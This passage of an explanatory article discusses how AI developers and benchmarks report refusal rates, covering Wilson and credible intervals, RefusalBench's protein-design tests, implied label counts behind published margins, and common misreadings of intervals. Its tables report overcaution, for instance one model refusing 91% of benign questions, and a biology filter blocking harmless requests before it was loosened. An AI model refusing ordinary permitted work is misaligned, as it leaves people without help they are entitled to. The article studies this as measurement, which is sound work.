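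Google reports changes instead of rates. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, the main text-safety score is 1.17 percentage points higher than for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and lower is better. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format. A rise from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the violations, while a rise from 20% to 21.17% would increase them only slightly. Google describes the two Flash models as performing similarly, but readers can't check that without the starting rate.

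### What public bodies recommend

The most directly useful official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The network tells evaluators to run several trials per prompt, record the model version, provider and sampling settings, state whether safeguards were on, and check automated judges against people. It also asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

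However, the network explicitly leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results. Its advice on trials and records applies to refusals just as well, but testers need another source to learn how to combine prompts or interpret an interval.

The network's guidance builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment until March 31, 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In a separate statistical report, NIST applied hierarchical models to 22 commercial LLMs on three benchmarks and split the variance into its sources. The UK AI Security Institute has released an open-source package of Bayesian models for analyzing an LLM's scores together with the quality of its automated judges. Developers' headline tables rarely show signs of these tools.

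### RefusalBench and its intervals

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, publish both counts and intervals. They asked 19 models 141 questions about protein design. The questions come in sets of three, which pose the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated pathogen. Every model answered every question five times at temperature 0.7, with the same short system prompt.

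They also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. The table combines some of the results on these prompts with refusal rates on benign questions from the live table, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. The live table shows a Wilson interval when the reader hovers over a rate.

| Model | Refusals on the 15 harmful prompts | 95% Wilson interval | Refusal rate on benign questions |
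|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 75 of 75 | 95.1% to 100% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 of 75 | 95.1% to 100% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 of 75 | 88.9% to 98.6% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 of 75 | 0.2% to 7.2% | 0% |

Readers can use the public counts to work out what the intervals cover. The 75 labels come from 15 prompts with five generations each. For the average over those 15 prompts, 95.1% to 100% is a reasonable interval. For new prompts of the same kind, five labels on one prompt may give little more information than one label. In the worst case, the data amount to only 15 independent observations, and the Wilson interval for 15 refusals in 15 starts at 80%. For any single prompt, with five refusals in five, the interval starts at 57%.

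RefusalBench also uses two definitions of refusal. Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals and empty or off-topic answers in their methods, but direct and indirect refusals in their results. The rate across all models barely changes (30.4% against 30.2%), but a reader who recomputes one model's rate may not get the published figure.

The paper and the website also use different definitions of the score for how well a model tells dangerous prompts from safe ones. The paper subtracts the refusal rate on benign questions from the rate on the riskiest protein questions, while the website subtracts it from the rate on the 15 harmful prompts. Grok 4.20 scores 0.79 in the paper and 0.97 on the website. Two of the three judges became unavailable after the first release, so a different panel judged the models added later, and Applied Scientific Intelligence warns readers about comparing scores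 across panels. A Wilson interval doesn't account for differences in the score's definition or the judging panel.

### A complete report in one paragraph

The following paragraph has everything a reader needs to interpret a refusal rate. All the names and numbers are invented.

> Example Lab tested Example-3 (snapshot of October 12, 2026) through the developer's API, with no system prompt, temperature 1, no top-p or top-k cutoff and default reasoning effort. The developer's safety classifiers were on, and blocked requests counted as refusals. The model answered 200 harmful English prompts 20 times each, for 4,000 outputs. An automated judge labeled 3,869 of them refusals. A person read the other 131 and reclassified 11 as refusals, for a total of 3,880, or 97.0%. A person also read 300 randomly chosen outputs that the judge had labeled refusals and found no errors. With one Jeffreys prior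 on the pooled rate, the 95% credible interval for these 200 prompts is 96.4% to 97.5%. For new prompts that the same people might write, an approximate 95% confidence interval, based on the spread between prompts, is 95.0% to 99.0%. The model refused 180 prompts all 20 times, ten prompts 19 times, five prompts 16 times and five prompts twice. Counts for every prompt are in the attached file.

Some omissions would matter much more than others:

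| Omitted detail | How much it could matter |
|---|---|
| Whether the pooled prior was Jeffreys or uniform | The estimate moves by about 0.01 points |
| Whether there was one pooled prior or 200 separate Jeffreys priors | The estimate falls from 97.0% to 94.8% |
| Which population the interval covers | The margin grows from about 0.5 points to 2 |
| The system prompt | The rate can move by tens of points |

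The last row comes from a smaller test in which Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their questions. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 points. Those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 27 to 87 points, although all three had refused almost nothing in the main test. The system prompt is therefore the most important detail to report, at least for models like these.

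Uncertainty from the check of the judge matters less here, but the stated interval doesn't include it. Even with no errors found in 300 labeled refusals, the error rate could still be up to about 1%. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 38 harmful answers, and counting them would lower the refusal rate to 96%.

After the system prompt, the counts for each prompt are the most valuable item to report. With them, a reader can change the prior, choose another threshold or fit a hierarchical model. They also show that the model complied 90% of the time on five prompts, which a reader could not infer from an average refusal rate of 97%.

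### Work back from a published margin

Without counts, a reader can still learn something from Anthropic's margins. If a margin $m$ is a 95% normal approximation and the labels are independent, the number of labels behind a rate $p$ is about

$$n \approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, this is 0.9467 × 0.0533 × (1.96/0.0073)², or about 3,600. The same calculation for the other models in the table gives very different numbers.

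| Model, without a system prompt | Harmless response rate | Implied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73% | 3,600 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21% | 26,000 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% ± 0.20% | 27,000 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16% | 53,000 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15% | 55,000 |

The last two models have twice as many implied labels as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is plausibly because Anthropic combines results with reasoning on and off when users can choose between them, which would double the number of answers.

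Fable 5.1 is the exception. With 27,000 labels, its margin would be about ±0.27. Anthropic may have collected fewer answers, calculated the margin differently (for example, by allowing for related prompts), or misprinted it. The shortfall is a factor of about seven, which is also the number of languages, possibly by coincidence.

If ±0.73 is a 95% margin, the interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 93.9% to 95.4%. If it is one standard error, the 95% interval runs from 93.2% to 96.1%, and every label count in the table falls to about a quarter of its listed value. Under both readings, the gap of 1.67 points is at least 2.2 standard errors, so Fable 5.1 is behind Opus 5 on this test, which is the conclusion that matters most to someone choosing a model.

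These figures don't show whether Fable 5.1 fails occasionally on every prompt or always on a few. If the 16 policy areas were the same size, all the failures could be in one area, where only 15% of responses would be harmless.

The true pattern is probably between the two, but closer to the patchy one. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to the illegal-substances area, while the rates for child safety and for suicide and self-harm are both above 99%. A table of counts by prompt, or even by policy area, would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing the prompts.

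### Misreadings of an interval

An interval's width shows how precisely a test measured the refusal rate, so a narrow interval is not evidence of safety. In RefusalBench's harmful-prompt test, Mistral Large 3 has a narrower interval than Gemini 3.1 Pro (7 points wide versus nearly 10), but it refused only once in 75 attempts, which is a very bad rate.

A high rate with a narrow interval can still mean many failures. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% ± 0.08% with the consumer application's system prompt, which would mean about 3,900 to 5,500 harmful answers per million requests like those in the test.

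Zero observed failures do not mean zero risk, though a table that prints 100% with no margin can make it look that way. A model that complied with 2% of requests would still refuse all 75 requests in a test 22% of the time. More labels would tighten the upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would still apply only to the conditions tested. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

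The third mistake is to apply an interval to a later version or a different setup. Fable 5's margin gives a range of 96.7% to 97.2%. Assuming that this range also held for Fable 5.1 would have been wrong by more than two points, and adding the system prompt changes Fable 5.1's result by almost five points. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 too, announcing the new version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card.

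A result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. In RefusalBench's harmful-prompt test, every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a content filter outside the model, and a developer can change such a filter at any time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% after launch to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. If the old filter had blocked 20% of a tester's harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 3%. A report should therefore give the test dates as well as the model's name, and anyone relying on an old result should first rerun at least a sample of the prompts.
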